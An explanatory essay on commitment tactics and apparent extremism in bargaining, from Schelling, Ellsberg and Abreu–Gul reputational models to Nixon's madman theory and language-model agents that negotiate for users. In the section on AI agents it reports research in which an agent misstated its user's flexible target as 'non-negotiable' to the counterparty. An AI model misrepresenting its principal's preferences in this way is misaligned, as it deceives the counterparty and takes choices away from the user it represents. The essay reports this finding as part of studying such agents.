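# Perceived extremism and commitment as bargaining tactics among people and AI agents

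## What it means to look extreme or committed in a negotiation

A negotiator uses a commitment tactic when they present their position as fixed, or as beyond their power to change, so that the other side must yield or go without an agreement. A negotiator can get a similar effect by seeming to have preferences so extreme that they would rather have no deal than an ordinary compromise. People use these tactics in wage talks, house sales, lawsuits and confrontations between nuclear powers. Economists and political scientists have studied them since the 1950s, and computer scientists have recently begun to measure them in language models that bargain for people.

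Researchers disagree about whether looking extreme or committed helps a negotiator. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because they use words like "tough" and "firm" to mean different things. We start with a bargain simple enough to work through with arithmetic.

### A desk worth between 60 and 100 dollars

A woman is selling a desk that is worth 60 dollars to her, so she would accept 60 or more. A man wants to buy it, but a shop across town sells the same model for 100, so he would pay up to 100. Their outside options are what they get if they reach no agreement: she keeps the desk, and he goes to the shop. (In negotiation textbooks, this is called the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.) Their reservation values, the worst prices they would accept, are 60 and 100.

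Here the outside option fixes the reservation value exactly. If the shop cut its price to 80, the man's reservation value would drop to 80, even though he would like the desk just as much. Tests of AI bargainers often fix the reservation value in the same way. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives each program a reservation price in its instructions and tells it that it can always trade with the market at that price if the bargaining fails.

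Any price from 60 to 100 suits both the buyer and the seller, so this interval is the range of possible agreement. At a price *p* in that range, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60, for a total of 40. In the setup of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), neither side can see the other's reservation value, so neither knows how wide the range is or whether there is one at all. If the shop charged 50, there would be no such range, and parting without a deal would be sensible. An impasse is worse, because the talks fail although some price might have suited both.

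Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even perfectly rational people must sometimes reach an impasse, so stubbornness need not be the cause. When valuations are private and their possible values overlap, no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade if both sides join willingly and no outsider subsidises it.

Suppose that each side's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, the desk sells at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, neither side writes its true valuation. Our seller, at 60, writes 65. Our buyer, at 100, writes 75, and the desk sells for 70. A buyer with a limit of 80, however, would write about 62, and the sale would fail even though the desk is worth 20 dollars more to the buyer than to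 the seller. No procedure of the kind just described yields larger gains on average in this setting. Even so, mild exaggeration by sensible people who aren't trying to look extreme prevents seven in every sixteen worthwhile deals, those in which the valuations are less than 25 dollars apart. These deals have the smallest gains, so about 84 per cent of the total gain survives.

### Belief sets the price

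Now suppose the buyer says he cannot pay more than 65, and the seller believes him. She thinks asking for more would lose the sale, and the desk is worth only 60 to her, so she sells at 65. Since his real limit was still 100, he gets 35 of the 40 dollars between that limit and hers.

If she had known that, she could have held out for nearly all of it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for people, includes a simulated counterparty that waits for the agent to disclose its reservation value, then offers exactly that value and refuses to move. The design is deliberately harsh because current language models often fail to exploit such a disclosure. A seller who believes the buyer's limit is 100 dollars may get 35 dollars more than one who believes it is 65, even if the buyer is the same.

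The man's real limit matters later, once she has answered. If she says "80, take it or leave it", a man who has only 65 will leave, while a man with a limit of 100 has good reason to pay. But she has to decide whether to say it before she knows which man she is dealing with, so she can rely only on what she believes. The political scientist McManus argues similarly in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* that a head of state's opponents react to the leader they think they face, so a successful pretence should work as well as the real thing.

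A false belief can also prevent a deal. Suppose the seller has promised her sister never to go below 70. A sale below 70 would gain her less than 10 dollars, so she will keep the promise if family peace is worth at least 10 dollars to her. She still wrongly believes that the buyer cannot go above 65, so she sees no price they could both accept and ends the conversation. At 70, he would have gained 30 dollars and she would have gained 10. He could run after her and offer 70, but then he would have to admit that he invented the 65, and she may well wonder whether the 70 is invented too and ask for 90. If he keeps quiet to avoid that, they reach an impasse, and he loses the desk because of a claim that would otherwise have got it for him cheaply.

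### Four things that pass for toughness

A seller who hears "I won't go above 65" may be facing any of four kinds of buyer. These buyers would not all react the same way to a firm "80, take it or leave it".

One buyer has only made an extreme opening offer. He starts at 62 because a low opening helps him get a low price, but his limit is still 100, so he pays the 80. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures how extreme an AI agent's opening is by the share of the bargaining range it claims. An opening of 62 claims 38 of the 40 dollars, or 95 per cent. The paper measures concessions separately, as the distance between the first and last offers divided by the number of offers after the first. The two need not go together, since a buyer can open at 62 and climb five dollars at a time, or open at 75 and never move.

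Another buyer has an extreme preference. Most people would value the desk at about 100, but he would rather go without it than pay more than 65. His refusal to pay 80 is rational, because he weighs gains and losses like anybody else and would readily accept a price of 65. In a dispute between states, the equivalent is a government that values one province enormously or hardly minds the losses a war would bring.

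A third buyer values the desk at 100 but has made a binding commitment to forfeit 35 dollars to a friend if he pays more than 65. The economist Schelling (1956) described a larger bet of this kind for a house buyer in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Even at a price of 66, the desk would now cost the third buyer 101 in total, more than it is worth to him, so he too refuses the price of 80, which he would have gladly accepted before the commitment. His tastes are ordinary, but he has changed his own incentives, and 65 is his true limit as long as the forfeit stands.

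The last buyer is unpredictable or irrational. If the seller asks for 80 dollars, he might storm out, whatever the desk is worth to him, or he might pay. Suppose he never storms out at 65. The seller gains 5 dollars from a sale at 65 and 20 from a sale at 80, so she does better on average by asking for 80 unless she thinks he is more than 75% likely to storm out. A buyer who only might leave therefore often fails to get the low price that a buyer who is certain to leave would get.

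### What talk can carry and what it cannot

Game theorists call a player's private characteristics, such as their limit, patience or temper, the player's type. Much of bargaining consists of guessing the other side's type. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test of AI negotiators, a language model playing the buyer has to infer three hidden parameters of the seller from the seller's offers and language.

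The easiest evidence for a person to give about their type is what they say. Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and binds nobody, such as "I can only pay 65", but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who knows her own ability when the firm does not. If she would be miserable in a job that did not fit her, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, the firm learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because an applicant of low ability would make it too.

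The desk buyer is in the worse of these two positions, because he wants the seller to think his limit is low whatever it is. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon) derives the same result for two states in a crisis. Leaving aside equilibria in which the rival picks its demands at random, a costless announcement of resolve changes nothing. If a statement did make the rival demand less, every government would make it, resolute or not, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

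People are somewhat less ruthless than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk realised more of the gains from trade than Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved possible for rational players. They suggest that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a claim, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In this sense, a claim is credible to the extent that listeners still believe it after considering the speaker's motives.

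A negotiator can show resolve more credibly with a costly signal, which is an act that someone without that resolve would lose too much by copying. Suppose the seller of a desk asks for 80 and the buyer walks away, hoping she will call him next week and accept 65. Somebody else may buy the desk in the meantime. A buyer whose limit is 65 loses nothing by walking away, since he could not have paid 80 anyway. A buyer whose limit is 100 gives up a sure gain of 20 for a chance at 35, which is a bad trade if the risk of losing the desk exceeds about 43 per cent. Above that risk, only the buyer with the lower limit walks away, so the seller can believe that his limit is low. If the risk is 10 per cent, both buyers would walk away, so she learns almost nothing about the buyer's limit.

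A signal is therefore credible only if, as Fearon puts it, it is costly in such a way that a less resolved party might not wish to send it. This means that even honest signallers must accept some loss or risk to be believed. The man with 65 dollars sometimes loses the desk, and a resolute government may rationally run a real risk of war. Fearon's later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes two ways of bearing the cost. A leader can tie hands, by arranging to suffer at home if he backs down, or sink costs, by spending money at the outset, for instance on mobilising troops. The buyer's forfeit ties his hands, since he pays it only if he gives in.

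Perceived extremism can be situational or dispositional. It is situational when observers believe it applies only to a particular issue or circumstance, as when a seller will not bargain over her father's desk but is easy-going about the chairs. It is dispositional when observers believe it is part of the negotiator's character and applies to every issue, so they expect the seller to be just as stubborn about the chairs, the lamp and the delivery date.

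### When a language model does the bargaining

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and carries it out with little supervision. When it negotiates for a user, it follows the wishes and limits the user has given it and exchanges messages and offers with a person or another agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an example. In December 2025, the company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Agents running on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone for approval. People later met to hand over the goods.

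Other arrangements involve the user more closely. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the agent can consult its user privately, and a deal stands only if the user consents. If the turns run out first, both sides get nothing.

Unlike the desk buyer, an agent negotiating for a user describes someone else's limit, and may misstate it. In one of these negotiations, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterparty that it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues use the term "preference hardening" for an agent presenting its user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed requirement. A counterpart who reads "65 is final" thus cannot tell whether 65 is the most the user can pay, the most the agent is allowed to offer, or a limit the agent made up. The simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built at least separates formal offers, which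 are binding, from messages, which are not. A buyer who formally offers 65 must pay it if the seller accepts, but is not held to a message saying "this is my last offer".

### Three views of whether it works

One view, dating back to Schelling and to Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), is that a negotiator who seems unable or unwilling to give way wins concessions, because the other side must then yield or lose the agreement. McManus sorted leaders by the kind of madness their opponents saw in them, and argued that extremism wins concessions only when it seems confined to the issue at hand. A third view is that a reputation for extremism harms a negotiator more than it helps, because it affects every later negotiation.

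## The view that apparent commitment wins concessions

The buyer and seller of the desk would both accept any price from 60 to 100 dollars, so it is hard to predict where they will settle. Whatever price one of them insists on, they would accept a slightly worse one rather than lose the deal, and if each knows the other's limit, each also knows that the other could concede more. Schelling thought such a bargain could end only when one side makes a final concession because it expects the other not to. A bargainer who can convince the other side that they won't concede gets the better price.

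Schelling argued that the surest way to appear committed is to give up the ability to retreat, which is why in bargaining "weakness is often strength". A man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets 10 dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect its own taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a stronger one. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop forces the other driver to give way, if the other driver notices. Schelling's bargainer leaves the other side with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident.

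In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he thought of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he hadn't read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw the idea in practice.

### Ways of tying one's own hands

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so Schelling suggests that the buyer make it true. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, much as the desk buyer stood to forfeit $35 to a friend. He shows the seller the contract, and unless she refuses out of spite, she sells for $16,000 and he never has to pay the forfeit.

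Schelling also found a flaw in this scheme. The seller can offer the third person, say, $100 to release the buyer from the bet. If the third person refuses, she will sell for $16,000 and he will win nothing. He does better to take the $100, which reopens the price to negotiation. The buyer can guard against this by betting with somebody the seller can't easily reach, or with so many people that she can't afford to negotiate with all of them.

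A buyer can also send an agent who lacks the authority to pay more. If a board of directors authorises its agent to spend $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot offer more. American diplomats are in a similar position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and will not reconvene in time to change them. Sometimes negotiators weaken their own authority. Union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may tell their members that the company can afford $2, and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. Management can then see that the officials risk losing their jobs if they compromise.

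Agents can also make threats more believable because their incentives differ from those of the people they represent. A person with a small claim from a car accident may not be believable when he threatens to sue. His insurance company is more believable because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident.

The insurer's advantage is an example of a third device, staking one's reputation. A union that bargains with many companies can argue that conceding to one would weaken its position with the others. A company with a single plant and a single union can't make that argument. A negotiator can also stake his reputation with his opponent, by arguing that if he gave in now, she would expect him to give in next time. But his reputation with other companies or the public commits him only if they can see both what he demanded and what he settled for. His opponent can therefore loosen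 the commitment by insisting on secret talks. She can also widen the agenda, for instance by replacing part of a wage demand with fringe benefits, so that nobody can tell exactly how far he retreated.

Schelling added that a negotiator can commit more credibly to a principle than to a number. Nobody would believe that a union was unshakeably committed to $2.07½ an hour, since $2.02¼ would be almost as good. A union committed to "cost-of-living increases" may arrive at the same $2.07½, but it has a reason to hold at that figure.

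These devices work only if the other side sees and understands them. Schelling imagined a society in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to say "$16,000, cross my heart" wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. If only some people are known to be bound by the words, they have an advantage over everybody else, whose final offers are not binding. Schelling found it remarkable that the real world had no simple, universal way to make such a commitment. Software that can prove what it will do may now come closer to one.

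Schelling gave examples of the tactic but did not count how often it succeeded or failed. He acknowledged that an observer can seldom tell whether people who appear to use it are doing so on purpose. The essay establishes that a bargainer who made a visible, irrevocable commitment would win if the other side had made none. As Schelling said, how often bargainers can make such a commitment is a separate, empirical question.

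### Ellsberg's critical risk

A buyer who walks away from a desk loses little, but a government that starts a war over a province may lose far more than the province is worth, so its rival has reason to doubt that it would fight. Ellsberg took up this problem in public lectures in Boston in March 1959, during the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin. He listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit as Schelling's house buyer did, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational.

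In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Casselman reconstructs Ellsberg's account of how plausible a threat must be to make complying the victim's better option. Suppose the victim loses 20 by complying. By resisting, he loses nothing if the threatener backs down, but 1,000 if the threatener carries out the threat. If the victim gives the second outcome a probability of *p*, his expected loss from resisting is 1,000 × *p*, which exceeds 20 when *p* is above 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In Casselman's own example, the victim loses 100 if the threat is carried out, and the critical risk is 20 per cent.

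This explains why a threat can work even when the victim thinks it is probably a bluff. Ellsberg's opening example was a woman who passed a note to a New York bank teller in December 1958. According to the note, the glass in front of her held acid, and she had two men in the bank. Casselman reports that the teller handed over $3,420. The money belonged to the bank and the face belonged to the teller, so even a small chance that the liquid was acid was enough. (The woman dropped the bag just outside the bank and ran away when somebody tried to hand it back.)

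The desk seller who faced an unpredictable buyer had a much higher threshold, 75 per cent, because losing the sale would have left her only 5 dollars worse off than selling at 65. Erratic behaviour is therefore a poor tactic against somebody with so little to lose, but it may be effective in winning territory from somebody who fears a nuclear war.

A larger threat can be less effective if the victim finds it less believable. Raising the damage from 100 to 1,000 lowers the critical risk from 20 to 2 per cent. But if it also lowers the victim's estimate of the chance that the threatener will act from 30 to 1 per cent, the larger threat fails where the smaller one would have worked. Schelling made a similar point about threatening atomic destruction for small misdemeanours. He wrote that such a threat would be far larger than necessary, but would fail only if the threatened person considered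 it too awful to be real and ignored it.

### Two kinds of madness, and Nixon's use of one remark

In another of the 1959 lectures, *The Political Uses of Madness*, Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a very costly war is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". McManus quotes his description of two ways to be convincingly mad.

A blackmailer with abnormal payoffs is predictable and rational, but he wants things that his opponent would not expect anybody to want. He may not care what he would lose in a war, or may regard anything short of total victory as worthless. He then sees fighting as in his interest, so an opponent who understands his preferences is almost certain that he will fight. The buyer who really would rather have no desk than pay more than 65 dollars has the same kind of extreme preference.

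An unpredictable blackmailer need not want war. In Ellsberg's phrase, he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". If the victim would lose 20 by complying and 1,000 if the threat were carried out, the critical risk is 2 per cent, so a 1 per cent risk is too small. It would be enough if the executed threat were more than a hundred times as bad as complying. Nuclear war could easily meet that condition, but hardly anything in ordinary commerce does.

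Richard Nixon made the best-known attempt to use the idea. His aide H. R. Haldeman later reported that Nixon spoke of a "Madman Theory" for ending the war in Vietnam. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be begging for peace within two days. The image he wanted to project combined Ellsberg's two kinds of madness, abnormal payoffs (the obsession with communism) and unpredictability (the uncontrollable anger).

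Nixon may not have taken these ideas from Ellsberg. Casselman notes that Ellsberg repeated two of the lectures in a Harvard seminar run by Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's Secretary of State, but Ellsberg did not believe that his arguments had influenced Nixon. He wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought the strategy would appeal to an American leader or be remotely advisable, and he told McManus that he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. Nixon is also not a good example of the theory's success. McManus cites research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon could not persuade opponents he was mad enough to carry out his nuclear threats.

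### What a small chance of obstinacy does to a rational opponent

Schelling's house buyer has a contract to show the seller, but most people who say "that's my final offer" have no such contract. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) works out what these people can gain from the mere possibility that they mean it. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys the large literature based on that paper.

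Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide a dollar. Ann demands a share a₁ and Ben a share a₂, which add up to more than 1. Each of them may be a commitment type, who never backs down from a fixed demand. Otherwise they are rational and can give in at any time. If Ann gives in, Ben gets a₂ and she gets 1 − a₂. Both would rather have money now than later, and they discount later money at interest rates r₁ for Ann and r₂ for Ben. A player's reputation is the probability that the other player assigns to their being a commitment type.

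If Ann is rational, she has no reason to reveal it, so she may hold out as an obstinate person would, and Ben may do the same. They are then in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to yield while delay hurts both. To predict the outcome, Abreu and Gul looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own.

Consider Ann's decision to wait a little longer. If Ben were very likely to give in soon, she would certainly wait. If he were very unlikely to, she would give in at once and save herself the delay. The contest can continue only if she is indifferent. Waiting costs her interest on the share she could have now, which is r₁(1 − a₂) per unit of time. If Ben gives in, she gets a₁ instead of 1 − a₂, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

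Ben's rate of giving way = r₁(1 − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Ann's rate follows from the same formula with the subscripts swapped. Oddly, Ben's rate depends on Ann's impatience rather than his own, because it has to keep her indifferent.

Suppose Ann and Ben both demand 0.6 and both have an interest rate of 0.1, or 10 per cent a year. Ann loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a year by waiting and would gain 0.2 if Ben surrendered. Ben's rate of surrender is therefore 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a year, or a chance of about 1.7 per cent in any given month. Ann's rate of surrender is the same.

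Holding out also changes what they believe about each other. Only rational players ever give in, so the longer Ben holds out, the more likely he is to be obstinate. By Bayes' rule, his reputation at any moment is his initial reputation divided by the probability that he would have lasted that long. That probability shrinks at a rate of 0.2 a year, so his reputation grows at the same rate and doubles about every three and a half years.

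Now suppose Ann starts with a reputation of 10 per cent and Ben with 2 per cent. At these rates, Ann's would reach 100 per cent after 11.5 years, when Ben's would be only 20 per cent. This can't happen in equilibrium, where both reputations must reach 100 per cent at the same moment. Otherwise, a rational Ben would know once Ann's reached 100 per cent that she was never going to yield, so he would surrender immediately. Ann would anticipate this and refuse to give in during the last few days before it, so Ben would have no reason to wait through those days.

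Ben's reputation must therefore jump from 2 to 10 per cent at the very beginning, which can happen only if there is a real chance that he gives in immediately. If he does so with probability 0.8, the remaining 0.2 includes the 0.02 of cases in which he is obstinate, and 0.02/0.2 is 10 per cent. (An obstinate Ben never yields, so a rational one must yield at once about 82 per cent of the time.) When the players' rates are equal, as here, the probability of immediate surrender is 1 minus the ratio of the weaker reputation to the stronger.

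A rational Ann gets 0.6 if Ben surrenders at once. If he doesn't, she is indifferent between fighting on and taking 0.4, so the rest of the game is worth 0.4 to her. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A rational Ben expects 0.4, the same as he would get by surrendering. Ann expects 0.16 more than she would get by giving in, even though she has no binding commitment and Ben thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that she is the person she appears to be.

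| Ann's reputation | Ben's reputation | Ann's demand | Ben's demand | Chance that Ben yields at once | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 23% | 0.43 | 0.45 |

When both start at 10 per cent, nobody needs a head start and nobody surrenders at once. Both expect 0.40, less than the 0.50 they would get by splitting the dollar immediately. Half the time, their contest lasts more than 1.7 years, and delay consumes about a fifth of the dollar. Looking tough has therefore gained neither of them anything. In this model, a reputation is valuable only to the extent that it exceeds the other side's. (The cost of delay sets the timescale: if waiting cost 10 per cent a day, as it might in a strike, the years would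 become days.)

### Why they don't meet in the middle

Ann and Ben don't just agree on 50 cents each because proposing the split would put either of them at a disadvantage. A commitment type would never offer a compromise, so if Ben does, Ann learns that he is rational, while he still thinks she may be obstinate. This is the second row of the table, where Ben's position is hopeless.

The game theorist Myerson had analysed this one-sided case in 1991. As Fanning and Wolitzky explain, he showed that if only one player might be obstinate and both are patient, that player gets almost everything an obstinate player would demand. This holds however small the probability of obstinacy is, and whichever player loses more from delay. If Ben refuses Ann's demand, he must be hoping that she will soon soften. Each time she doesn't, he has to raise his estimate of the chance that she never will, so he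 can't hold out for ever. When the players can make offers frequently, this takes almost no time, so he might as well give in at the start.

Abreu and Gul used this result to show that their conclusions hold for almost any bargaining procedure, as long as both sides can make frequent offers. Whoever first departs from an obstinate demand has in effect surrendered. The theory thus suggests that people may refuse to propose a sensible compromise because proposing one would weaken their position.

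The last row of the table shows that Ann can do better by demanding less. If she lowers her demand from 0.60 to 0.55 and keeps the same reputation, her expected share rises from 0.40 to 0.43. Ben loses less by accepting a smaller demand, so under the formula Ann's reputation grows faster than his, and he now has to surrender at once 23 per cent of the time. Ben gains even more than Ann, because surrendering now leaves him with a larger share. A negotiator who opens with an extreme demand in order to seem committed may be confusing looking immovable, which helps Ann, with looking greedy, which hurts her.

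Having a way to prove one's case doesn't always help either. In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021), a player with a justified claim goes to court whenever the opportunity arises, and a player with an unjustified claim can bluff by doing the same. An unjustified player who doesn't sue looks weaker each day, because a justified one would probably have sued by then. If opportunities to sue come often enough, the unjustified player has to accept the other side's terms at once, and does worse than if nobody could sue.

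In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) summarize the standard result for two bargainers as "toughness pays", but they find that this result can fail for a player who must maintain one reputation in several disputes at once.

### Where obstinate people might come from

All of this depends on Ben's belief that some people really are obstinate. If he were sure that nobody was, Ann would have nobody to imitate. McManus describes two models that address this in international conflict, where the alternative to a deal is war.

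Little and Zeitzoff (2017) model preferences that evolve over generations. Some of their players are "irrationally tough" and reject low offers even when fighting would leave them worse off. These players can survive because opponents who know they are tough make them better offers, and the gain can outweigh the losses from occasional unnecessary fights. This suggests how the obstinate types that Abreu and Gul assume could persist.

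Acharya and Grillo (2015) find that a rational leader can sometimes improve their expected outcome by pretending to be crazy. The crazy player in their model makes unreasonable offers and always chooses the most aggressive option available, including war, whereas Abreu and Gul's commitment type merely waits. McManus thinks both models support the view that madness can be advantageous, but warns that they rest on narrow definitions of madness and particular assumptions about how the bargaining proceeds.

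### When both sides commit

The main objection to the tactic, which Schelling raised himself, is that both sides can use it. Suppose a buyer and a seller in his "cross my heart" society have to bargain over a house by letter. The buyer signs an oath to pay no more than $16,000, and before it arrives, the seller signs an oath to accept no less than $19,000. Neither can retreat, so the sale fails even though both wanted it. Schelling thought fear of this outcome would deter some people from committing themselves. He also thought bargaining by letter would favor anyone known to be unable to receive mail, since news of the other side's oath could not deter that person from signing.

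The economist Crawford (1982) modelled bargainers who state their demands before they know whether they will be able to back down. A simplified version shows why they may knowingly risk deadlock, even if they fear it. Ann and Ben are again dividing a dollar, and each can try to commit to a demand of 80 cents. Each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one of them ends up committed, the other accepts 20 cents. If neither does, they split the dollar evenly, and if both do, they get nothing.

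Suppose Ben is going to try to commit. If Ann doesn't try, she gets 20 cents half the time and 50 cents the other half, an average of 35. If she does, she is equally likely to get 80, 50, 20 or 0 cents, an average of 37.5, so trying is better. Trying is also better if Ben doesn't, because she then averages 65 cents instead of 50. The same is true for Ben, so both try, and each averages 37.5 cents, although both would have had 50 if neither had tried. They reach an impasse a quarter of the time, even though neither has private information about what the dollar is worth or makes a mistake.

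Defenders of the view can reply, in part, that sensible bargainers will moderate their demands. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Kambe (1999) that shares Crawford's assumption about demands but adds Abreu and Gul's war of attrition. A bargainer who has asked for too much can't see whether the other side is stuck or merely waiting, so she can no longer count on a quick surrender. In equilibrium, the players choose demands that add up to one dollar and would leave neither side weaker in the war of attrition. If Ann has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck, Ben has a 2 per cent chance, and their interest rates are equal, Ann asks for 63 cents and Ben for 37, and they agree at once. If Ann asked for more, she would become the weaker side and could expect no more than the 63 cents that Ben's demand leaves her.

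In Kambe's model, Ann keeps her advantage, but it fades when true obstinacy is rare. Suppose Ann's chance of getting stuck is one in a million and Ben's is one in five million. She is still five times as likely to get stuck as he is, but her share falls to 53 cents. Shares depend on the logarithms of the two probabilities, which become nearly equal as both probabilities shrink. Abreu and Gul reach a similar conclusion when players can choose from a wide range of demands. As each side's chance of being obstinate approaches zero, bargainers agree immediately and divide the dollar according to their patience. If Ben's interest rate is twice Ann's, she gets two thirds. To profit from looking obstinate, a bargainer therefore needs a fair number of people to be truly obstinate, or an opponent who can't look obstinate at all.

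Immediate agreement also requires that the players have little private information beyond whether they are obstinate. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, Pei and Vairo (2023) consider a seller whose production cost may be low or high, which the buyer can't observe. If the buyer offers a price between the two costs, a high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so he can hold out for the buyer's entire gain. This demand succeeds only after a long wait, which deters a low-cost seller from copying him, because a low-cost seller has more profit to postpone and so loses more by waiting. The delay persists even when hardly anybody is obstinate, provided that the two costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough.

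### What people did in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the Abreu–Gul model on human subjects. Bargainers first stated their demands. If the demands were incompatible, each bargainer could then hold out or give in. The experimenters also introduced obstinate types, which never backed down from their demands, so that the other subjects had somebody to imitate.

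The subjects often imitated the obstinate types by making the same demands, although nobody had told them to bluff. The theory depends on this behaviour more than on any other. Embrey and colleagues also found that some people did the reverse and opened with a demand that already gave way to the obstinate one, such as asking for 40 cents against somebody who insists on 60.

In other respects, people bargained less prudently than Abreu and Gul's theory predicts. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser report that the subjects made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts. One explanation is that they faced, or thought they faced, more obstinacy than the experimenters had introduced. Some people may refuse to concede out of pride or a sense of fairness, and others may expect them to. If so, a reputation for obstinacy might be worth more among real people than in the theory's limiting case, where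 obstinate types almost vanish. But the longer conflicts also used up more of what the bargainers had to divide, so the experiment is better evidence that people try to look committed than that they gain by doing so.

Outside the laboratory, too, bargainers often fail to agree quickly. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a study by Backus and colleagues (2020) of eBay's Best Offer system, which lets buyers and sellers haggle over a listed item. About a third of these negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many failed, some after a considerable delay. Real or pretended obstinacy could explain this. So could the private valuations that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, which cause even perfectly flexible traders to miss some worthwhile deals.

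## The view that extremism helps only when it seems confined to one issue

In Abreu and Gul's model, Ann and Ben divide a dollar once, so if Ben gives in, he takes his 40 cents and never has to deal with Ann again. But a government that gives up a province to a neighbour may face a demand for another the following year. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus argues that the prospect of further demands determines whether apparent madness helps or harms a leader.

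Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether it pays to look mad, but most had left madness undefined or studied only one form of it. McManus classifies leaders by how their opponents expect them to make decisions. She leaves out psychiatric diagnoses, partly because psychologists often disagree about them, but mainly because a diagnosis would make little difference to an opponent. If opponents expect a leader to attack without considering the consequences, they will respond in much the same way whether they blame bipolar disorder or poor impulse control.

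### Four kinds of apparent madness

McManus begins by distinguishing two kinds of leaders, building on Ellsberg's two kinds of madness. Some leaders seem rational but have extreme preferences, which in her account can include a taste for risk. Others seem not to weigh consequences at all, at least some of the time. In a conflict, the most likely reason is anger. Even occasional lapses matter, because an opponent can't tell when the next one will come.

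She then asks whether opponents think the madness is situational or dispositional. Extreme preferences are situational if the leader is obsessed with, for example, one historic region, and dispositional if he always wants more than he has. Lapses in rationality are situational if he is rational until somebody provokes him, and dispositional if a mood swing or a delusion could lead him to attack.

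Combining the two distinctions gives four types. McManus makes a prediction about each and illustrates it with one leader.

| | Extreme preferences | Departures from weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) | Harmful (Qaddafi) |

These predictions are about coercive bargaining, which McManus defines as bargaining between adversaries under a threat of military force. She acknowledges that real leaders may fall between the types.

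### Why a threat needs an assurance

Schelling wrote in a later book that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't". Somebody who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Extreme preferences make the threat more believable, since a leader who hardly minds war is more likely to start one. But if he hardly minds war over any issue, those preferences also make the assurance less believable.

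Suppose a state receives a demand for a border district and is certain that refusing means war. It would lose 20 by giving up the district and 60 by fighting now. If it expects no further demands, it yields, because 20 is less than 60. If it expects four such demands in total, it would lose 80 by yielding to all of them, so it fights over the first. The threat is fully credible in both cases, but it fails in the second because the state expects the leader to demand more.

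The target could instead yield now and fight later. It would then lose 20 by giving up the district, plus whatever it lost in the later war, so yielding is worthwhile only if the later losses would be less than 40. A country that is rearming quickly might expect this, and McManus accepts that states sometimes comply to delay a conflict. But a concession often strengthens the side that receives it, which increases the target's losses in the later war. A target that thinks war is inevitable then has a reason to fight now.

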